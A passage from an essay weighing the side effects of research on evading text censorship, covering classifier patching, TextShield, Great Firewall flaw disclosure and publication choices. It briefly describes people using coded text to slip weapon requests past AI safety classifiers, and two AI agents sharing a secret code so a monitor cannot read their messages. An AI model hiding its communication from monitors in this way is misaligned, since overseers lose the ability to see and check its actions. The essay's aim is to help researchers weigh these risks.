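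That is a benefit as long as developers can fix the weaknesses they find. If they can't, the risk keeps growing. Suppose that on each day a technique works, there is a chance *p* that somebody uses it to get help with a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in *T* days is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If the daily risk *p* is 0.01%, the total risk is 0.01% if the developer patches the technique within a day, 0.3% if the patch takes 30 days, and 31% over ten years if no patch comes. The value of *p* is invented and wouldn't stay constant, but even a small daily risk can add up to a large one over years.

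Mistakes are also harder for AI developers to undo. A platform can delete a threat it missed yesterday, but a developer can't take back instructions for making a weapon. Developers have other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or checking who its customers are. They can also block a whole subject, as Anthropic did with almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. If the classifier had a flaw that couldn't be patched, that kind of block might have to stay, and much of the harm would fall on biology students.

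The most durable ways to evade a censor don't transfer easily to chatbots, because the user would have to explain the code to the chatbot in text that a safety classifier could read. That obstacle wouldn't apply to two AI agents that shared a secret, because a monitor reading their messages would be in the same position as a censor reading messages between friends. A technique would also add little risk if people could get the same help from a freely downloadable model that has no safety classifier. The concern therefore rests more on how bad a single failure could be than on evidence that research into censorship would cause one.

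### How evasions become training data

Censors can learn from published evasions, and there is good evidence of researchers turning them into defences. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, built a defence against altered Chinese text at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It works in three steps:

1. A program alters ordinary sentences with six methods that real users favour, including inserted symbols, split characters, lookalikes and sound-alikes.
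2. A translation model learns from two million pairs of altered and original sentences how to undo the alterations.
3. A classifier reads the repaired text and represents each character by its meaning, appearance and pronunciation, so that a disguised word still resembles the original.

The first test of TextShield used altered posts that real people had written. For posts with one altered word, the best versions of TextShield raised the detection of abuse from 49% to 92% and of pornography from 50% to 94%. They lost at most two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary text. Two existing spelling correctors mostly made little difference.

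Li and colleagues then used a program to search for alterations that would fool each classifier. They ran the same attack on four commercial moderation services. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Classifier | Abuse | Pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 87% | 88% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 94% | 90% |
| Huawei Moderation | 89% | 81% |
| Netease Yidun | 90% | 82% |
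| TextShield, version 1 | 22% | 24% |
| TextShield, version 2 | 27% | 25% |

The attack program needed an average of 56 to 64 queries per success against TextShield, and each query returned the classifier's confidence, which people posting under censorship can't see.

Li and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were integrating TextShield with GreenNet. This shows Alibaba intended to use TextShield, but doesn't confirm that it ever did. The researchers tested the system on abuse and pornography rather than political speech, though an operator could train it on altered political posts.

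Censorship research probably didn't teach Li and colleagues many new tricks. Over 98% of the altered posts they had collected from real users fitted one of their six methods, so anyone with access to a platform's posts could have learned the methods there. But they didn't have enough altered posts. They explain that collecting them by hand was slow and expensive, and that no automatic attack for Chinese text existed. (The homophone program from 2015 did generate altered text automatically, but it wasn't designed to attack a classifier.) They therefore adapted an attack on English classifiers and used its alterations to make their training data. A working program can help a censor more than a description of a trick that users already know.

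Huertas-García and colleagues published a program that camouflages words in more than 20 languages, along with a detector they had trained on its output. *RiskChainBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include restoring disguised platform messages, cites both the coded restaurant reviews and ToxiCloakCN. A good classifier may need only a few thousand examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small, freely available Qwen model on about 3,200 labelled videos, half of them harmful, and it caught 92% of the harmful videos in a test. Claude Opus 4.1, which had instructions but no fine-tuning for the task, caught 31%.

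Knowing how a trick works doesn't guarantee a defence against it. Xiao and colleagues tried to help models understand sound-alikes by adding the pronunciation of each sentence to the prompt. With instructions in Chinese, this raised GPT-4o's score on the disguised sentences only from 0.73 to 0.74, and it lowered the scores of three smaller models. TextShield repaired fewer than 20% of the sound-alikes in abusive posts but still caught most of the posts, probably because repairing one or two words is often enough.

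Publishing an evasion technique can help censors detect it, which harms the people the research is meant to help, including those who were already using the technique quietly. If the technique relies on a secret key, publication gives the censor little to train on. For the disguises that researchers mostly study, publication almost certainly helps censors, though they would learn much of the same from their own data.

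### Harsher blocking

A censor that can't recognise a technique can still make it harder to use. It can ban accounts it suspects, restrict who may post, or close the channel, such as a comment section or a whole app. Closing the channel, like patching, becomes worthwhile when the censor cares more about stopping the banned posts than about what it would lose by doing so. A technique that nobody can patch is therefore more likely to provoke closure as more people use it. Closure takes the channel away from everyone on it, including people who have never written in code.

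There is little evidence that disguised writing has provoked harsher censorship. Governments have shut down the internet during unrest, and China has blocked random-looking traffic that it couldn't read, but neither case involved coded posts. China's September 2025 crackdown on videos that harm teenagers shows what operators can do under state pressure. Zhou and colleagues ran two accounts before and after the crackdown. Harmful videos made up 14.6% and 12.9% of the accounts' recommendations in July, 2.9% and 3.1% in October, and 3.1% and 3.9% in December.

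So the apps apparently could have been doing much more, even though many of the videos were disguised. The real fall may have been smaller than measured, because the researchers' classifier would have missed any new disguises that creators adopted after the crackdown. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure how many harmless videos disappeared. The episode is decent evidence that a state can push platforms into stricter enforcement, but it doesn't show that evasion caused the crackdown.

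Douyin and Kwai offer a restricted feed called "Youth Mode", and the researchers found no harmful videos among 8,551 that it showed them. Only 31% to 42% of teenagers use it, depending on age, and many of the rest call it dull or too restrictive. A government that cared less about what users want could make such a mode compulsory for adults. If the operator chose every item in advance, people could reach strangers with a coded post only if it also fooled the operator.

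A censor might also treat coded writing as suspicious in itself, and many innocent people write that way out of habit. Zaghouani and colleagues wrote a prompt from an imaginary person who punches a pillow to relieve stress and spells part of the word "pillow" in Latin letters. They label the prompt harmless and the spelling probably habitual. A classifier that treated such spellings as a sign of guilt would flag it.

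### Costs to readers

Disguised text is harder to find. People looking for news of a protest, and historians studying it years later, will search for its ordinary name. Huertas-García and colleagues describe a theory that early hackers began replacing letters with symbols to keep their material out of keyword searches.

People in distress who search with disguised words can also miss offers of help. When Huertas-García and colleagues searched TikTok for "self-harm", the app directed them to a support contact. An altered spelling bypassed the contact and led to videos that might have encouraged self-harm.

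Disguised text may also be harder to follow for blind people who use screen readers, which read text aloud, depending on the disguise. A Chinese sound-alike should come out nearly right, although the tone may be wrong. A lookalike character would be read as a different word, and an emoji is usually read as its name. Deaf readers might find sound-alikes harder than lookalikes. These are guesses from how the disguises work, because researchers usually test disguised text on people reading a screen without assistive software.

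Translation has a similar problem. A program that translates "newspaper eat" literally turns a complaint about food into nonsense. This helps a reviewer who wants to hide the complaint from the restaurant's owner, but it also hides the warning from other customers who can't read Chinese. Many translation programs now use language models, and in the COVID-19 tests by Fillies and colleagues, one code word was often enough to stop GPT-4o-mini from recovering a statement. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't ask the model to translate.

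Xiao and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence because higher shares made the sentences hard to understand, even for fluent readers. Writers who want to be read have a reason to stay below that limit, so most readers probably need only a little extra effort to read disguised text. Readers who rely on software may not be able to read it at all.

### Benefits to other people

The research could also help users of platforms with legitimate moderation. Of the four commercial services, Netease Yidun was the most accurate on ordinary abuse and Baidu TextCensoring on ordinary pornography, but attacks on those same tasks fooled both about 90% of the time. A website that chose a service by its accuracy on ordinary posts could easily have picked one that usually failed against people trying to evade it.

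Knowing how people disguise posts can also save platforms from labelling thousands of examples. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on labelled posts, and both detected coded language with about 68% accuracy on posts built around unfamiliar keywords. Language models given four examples and a description of how codes work reached 83% or 84%. The researchers published their code and the data they were allowed to share, so small platforms can use them.

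Studying evasion can also reveal when blocking is the wrong response. Chancellor's team proposed that Instagram keep the eating disorder hashtags searchable but show links to support organisations or suggest recovery-related search terms. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that overcautious AI models frustrate people with harmless questions and may discourage vulnerable people from seeking support. Their prompts include 113 that sound dangerous but should get an ordinary answer, which developers can use to measure this overcaution.

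The case for these benefits is fairly strong, because most researchers who study disguised text are already trying to improve moderation. For the same reason, research aimed at helping dissidents would add less than it would in a neglected field. Censors can also download the same data and descriptions.

### Which effects matter most

The effects below are ranked by how much they should count against the research, with the most serious first and the benefits last. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these risks.

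| Side effect | Who bears it | Likelihood | Severity | If the technique is more durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed groups hide abuse | Their victims | Moderate | Severe | Much worse |
| People evade AI safety classifiers | Potentially anyone | Low | Possibly catastrophic | Much worse |
| Censors block more | Everyone on the platform | Moderate during a crisis, otherwise low | Moderate to severe | Worse |
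| Censors improve their classifiers | People under censorship | Very high | Moderate | Smaller |
| Scammers, harassers and promoters of self-harm evade moderation | Their targets and vulnerable users | High, and already happening | Often serious, but mostly not due to research | Somewhat worse |
| Text becomes harder to read or find | Readers, especially those who rely on software | Very high | Usually mild | Lasts longer |
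| Platforms improve moderation | Their users, who benefit | High | A moderate benefit | Smaller |

Use by closed groups ranks above AI misuse among the side effects because these groups could use a durable code much as dissidents would, whereas AI misuse also requires a chatbot to understand the code. Someone who thinks a disaster involving AI is likely could reasonably reverse that order.

Durability makes the top three side effects worse, but it reduces what censors and platforms can learn. A disguise that an operator can patch against within a day gives little lasting help to criminals or dissidents. Its main long-term effect may be to improve the classifiers of whoever studies it.

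The most durable known techniques hide messages with a secret key, and researchers published ways of doing this long before LLMs. Another proof that these techniques work would add little risk, but an app that made them easy to use could add much more, because it would help people who can't follow the mathematics, abusers as well as dissidents.

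## Decisions about what to study and what to publish

Whether researchers can manage these side effects depends largely on whom they tell about a technique and when. For software flaws, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the operator, allows time for a patch, and then publishes, so most users are safe by the time attackers read about it.

The censor is the one who would patch an evasion technique, and the patch would harm the people the research is meant to help. Reporting the technique before publication would give the censor a head start over those people. But staying silent isn't always right, because a censor's equipment can have flaws that endanger ordinary users. This problem arose in two recent studies of the Great Firewall.

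### Flaws in the Great Firewall

When someone in China looks up the address of a blocked website, the firewall sends back a forged reply with a wrong address. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in some of the devices that sent these replies. A malformed request made a device include as many as 125 bytes of its memory in the reply. The researchers sent marked traffic past the firewall and found some of the marks in later replies, so anyone who sent such a request could receive pieces of other people's internet traffic.

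The researchers began measuring the leak in October 2021. They planned to learn as much as they could about the firewall before reporting the leak to CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre. The firewall's operators fixed it before they reported it, with an incomplete patch in November 2023 and a full one in March 2024.

Fan and colleagues planned to report the bug because it put users' privacy at risk and fixing it would not help the firewall block more. They write that their allegiance is "not to bug-fixing in the abstract, but to the security of ...", and they would not have felt obliged to report a bug that only made the firewall block less.

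That principle is hard to reconcile with a two-year wait, which left users exposed. Others could find the bug too, and two researchers who later joined the project did so independently in 2023. Fan and colleagues argue that studying the firewall for longer might prevent greater harm later, which is possible but hard to check. Their university's ethics board exempted the project because it did not count as research on human subjects, but the team stresses that an exemption is not ethical approval. According to CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data*, the conference accepted the paper without endorsing its methods and advised researchers to seek legal guidance before doing similar work.

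The other study concerns QUIC, a newer protocol that carried over 30% of web requests in 2024. The firewall began blocking QUIC connections to particular websites that April. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found several weaknesses in the new filter and decided whom to tell about them based on who could be harmed.

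| Weakness | Who could get hurt | Whom they told first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can make the firewall cut other people's connections | Internet users | CNCERT and Fang Binxing, often called the father of the firewall | No reply, then a partial fix |
| Heavy QUIC traffic makes the filter miss connections | Only the censor | Developers of anti-censorship tools | Publication |
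| Some connections can slip past the filter | Only the censor | Developers of browsers and anti-censorship tools | Updates to several tools, then publication |

The firewall responds to a forbidden QUIC request by blocking the sender's traffic to that destination for three minutes, so an attacker who forges the sender's address can get somebody else blocked. The researchers tried this only on their own machines. Seventeen of the 32 servers they rented around the world lost most of their contact with a server in China.

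Zohaib and colleagues emailed CNCERT and Fang on 22 January 2025, in English and Chinese, and recommended removing the filter. Nobody replied, but over the next month their private English web page about the flaw received 37 visits. On 13 March the filter stopped reacting to QUIC traffic from outside China, which blocked attackers abroad but not those inside the country. They don't know whether their email caused the change.

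The researchers who found that heavy traffic could overload the filter did not warn the censor, because doing so would have let it fix the weakness before anyone else knew. They accept that publication might also prompt a fix, but they think the censor probably knew already and that the finding will help engineers design protocols that take more resources to censor.

Telling developers first worked well. A software library that many tools use added a way past the filter on 23 May 2025. Four popular anti-censorship tools had adopted it by 7 June, so their users only had to install an update.

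The two teams follow roughly the same rule, which is to report flaws that endanger users but not flaws that only weaken censorship. This rule is harder to apply to language models. The QUIC filter is used by one censor for one purpose, but a censor, a platform and an AI developer might all use the same language model, so a flaw in it could both weaken censorship and endanger users. Reporting such a flaw to CNCERT would also be riskier than reporting a network bug, because two of the researchers who built the classifier that looks up Chinese slang work there.

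### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to decide. They compare how much a publication would help people who want to misuse a finding with how much it would help those trying to stop them. The answer depends on four main questions:

1. Would each side have got the knowledge anyway?
2. Can each side understand and use it?
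3. Does a good defence exist, and will publication get more people working on one?
4. How easily can defenders put that defence in place everywhere?

Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the lock case, because AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

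Publication helps people most if they are skilled enough to use a finding but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what researchers release. A paper without code mainly helps experts, while a finished program helps people who could not have written one.

To apply this to censorship, suppose that people can understand a style of writing without a key, but most classifiers misread it. Operators would need six months to train their classifiers to recognise it, much longer than patches seem to take today. Suppose also that large chatbots understand the style, but the smaller classifiers guarding them do not. In the framework's terms, a dissident who uses the style is an attacker, and so is somebody who uses it to get a chatbot's help with a weapon.

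| Question | A censor defends against dissidents | A safety team defends against people seeking dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers discover the style themselves? | Probably not, since testing it could get them arrested | Some would, since failed attempts usually cost them little |
| Would the defender discover it? | Probably, once many posts used it | Perhaps, if its testers looked for it |
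| Who could use a paper without a program? | The censor's engineers, but few dissidents | The safety team and some skilled attackers |
| What could the defender do? | Retrain in six months, and delete suspicious posts meanwhile | Retrain in six months, and block whole subjects meanwhile |
| Could it apply the defence everywhere? | Yes, on platforms it controls | Yes, on its own service, but not on models people have already downloaded |

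The usual precautions make sense for the safety team. Researchers can report the style privately, wait for the patch, and publish a paper without releasing a program. The previous section used an invented figure of 0.01% for the added daily risk of disaster. If earlier publication would have added that much risk, waiting six months would avoid a total risk of about 1.8%.

The same precautions backfire when the defender is a censor. A paper published without a program gives the censor's engineers most of what they need but dissidents very little. An easy-to-use program would help dissidents more, but it would also help scammers and abusers.

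Researchers could reduce this conflict by telling safety teams first, waiting six months for their patch, and only then telling dissidents. The censor would still be unprepared if the patch hadn't reached it. But Google and OpenAI have released safety classifiers that anyone can download, so a censor could obtain a patched one before dissidents had heard of the style. This plan also wouldn't protect platforms that the researchers didn't warn.

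### Who counts as the attacker

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) objects to the assumption that people who attack AI systems are wrongdoers. People often can't opt out of police face recognition or vote on its use, so fooling it may be their only way to resist. An attacker might also be a researcher checking whether a lender's model uses race. On this view, making an AI system more secure is a political act, because it makes the system harder to resist.

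Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Adversarial for Good?*, a study of how AI researchers describe such work. They read 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The meeting required authors to include a statement on their work's effects on society, and 88 of the papers had one. Of those 88, 62 treated resistance to attack as good in itself and 11 did not. Thirty-eight treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, while eight rejected that view.

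These figures are only moderate evidence of what the researchers believe. They cover one conference in one year, and 58 of the statements mainly repeated their papers' conclusions or plans, so some authors may have given the question little thought. But the pattern is consistent with the research on disguised text, most of which aims to improve detection.

Albert and colleagues themselves point out that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and the best reply to their 2020 paper starts from this point. Someone who publishes a way to fool the system can't control whether protesters or robbers use it. The attack may do good when a protester uses it, but the case for publishing it must also account for the harm robbers could do with it.

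This reply is stronger for text classifiers than for face recognition. Someone who wants police to stop using face recognition may welcome anything that makes it useless. Far fewer people would want platforms to stop detecting threats, or AI companies to stop detecting requests for help with nerve gas. The reply gives researchers a reason to prefer techniques that help dissidents much more than they help anyone else, though it doesn't show that all research on evasion is wrong.

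*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes a weaker condition, that beneficial attacks should not introduce "new kinds of societal harm". Scams and abuse are old kinds of harm, so a technique that made them much harder to detect could meet this condition. A better test would also consider how much a technique increased existing harms.

Albert and colleagues also want companies that sell AI systems to check their customers' human rights records and to refuse to help governments make their face recognition harder for protesters to fool. They concede that similar voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing commercial spyware.

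### Choosing what to release

Researchers have at least five options, which differ in how many people can check the work and how many can use it.

| Option | Side effects it reduces | Cost in scrutiny | Cost in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Few, though platforms and AI developers can make repairs sooner | None | None at first, but the censor learns too |
| Publish measurements without tools | Misuse by people who couldn't build the tool | Moderate, since others can't repeat every test | High, since few writers gain a new technique |
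| Release to trusted groups | Misuse and help to censors, until somebody leaks it | High | High |
| Study techniques tied to one language or censor | Misuse elsewhere, if the technique really is limited | Moderate, since fewer people can check it | High outside that group |
| Don't do the work | Everything the research would have caused | Complete | Complete |

Full publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and people under censorship may depend on that. For example, the homophone paper includes the counts, so readers can tell that it overstated its results. Anyone could obtain the photo cloaking tools, so independent researchers could show that they failed. If only a few activists had used the tools in secret, those activists might have gone on trusting them.

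A censor can train a classifier on the same data that outsiders need to check an evasion technique. Barez and colleagues want AI conferences to reserve places for research that helps people resist surveillance, and want researchers to measure progress on shared datasets. For disguised text, a shared dataset of successful evasions would give a censor nearly the same data it would otherwise have to collect itself.

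Publishing only measurements is safer, and writers can still learn from them which disguises no longer work. That warning may help writers more than a new technique would, since trusting a disguise that no longer works can lead to arrest. The published results also need not list every kind of disguise that a classifier misses, because the censor could use that list to decide what to fix first.

Measuring censorship can endanger people. A 2015 study called Encore sent requests for censored web pages through ordinary people's browsers. According to Lantern, which develops an anti-censorship tool, the conference committee that accepted the paper feared that users might be punished in countries without due process, and thought most of them would not have consented. Researchers who study text can avoid this risk by testing models on their own computers, though the results may not match those from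 a censor's system.

Release to trusted groups suits software better than coded language. Zohaib and colleagues told developers about the flaw first, and the developers protected many users who knew nothing about it. A writing technique would have to spread from the trusted group to its readers, and somebody might reveal it on the way. Censors may also look for where people learn it. Wendzel and colleagues cite a 2016 survey which found that censors focused on how people discover and set up evasion tools, while researchers focused on disguising the traffic.

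Limiting a technique to one language may not limit its misuse. A trick that hides Kazakh posts from a censor might also hide dangerous requests in Kazakh from an AI developer. Limiting a technique to one censor has a different problem, because a patch made for that censor could reach others that share its supplier. CCC's *A Tale of Two Leaks*, a talk about leaked files from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, describes how the company develops censorship software for the Great Firewall and for Pakistan, Myanmar, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia.

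A technique that exploits the censor's politics, such as satirical praise of a leader, is easier to contain than one that exploits a weakness in the model. Such praise wouldn't help a scammer or somebody asking a chatbot about nerve gas, so research on it would have few side effects.

Not doing the research avoids only the harm it would have added. For misspellings and puns, that harm is probably small, because moderation researchers already publish similar findings. Not doing the research would also leave dissidents relying on disguises that nobody had tested for them.

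The choice is different for a general technique that needs no key and would take years to patch. Telling safety teams first would help little if they couldn't fix the flaw, and nobody could take the technique back after a leak. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else would soon discover it, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers who would want the whole field to keep such a technique secret have a good reason not to look for it.
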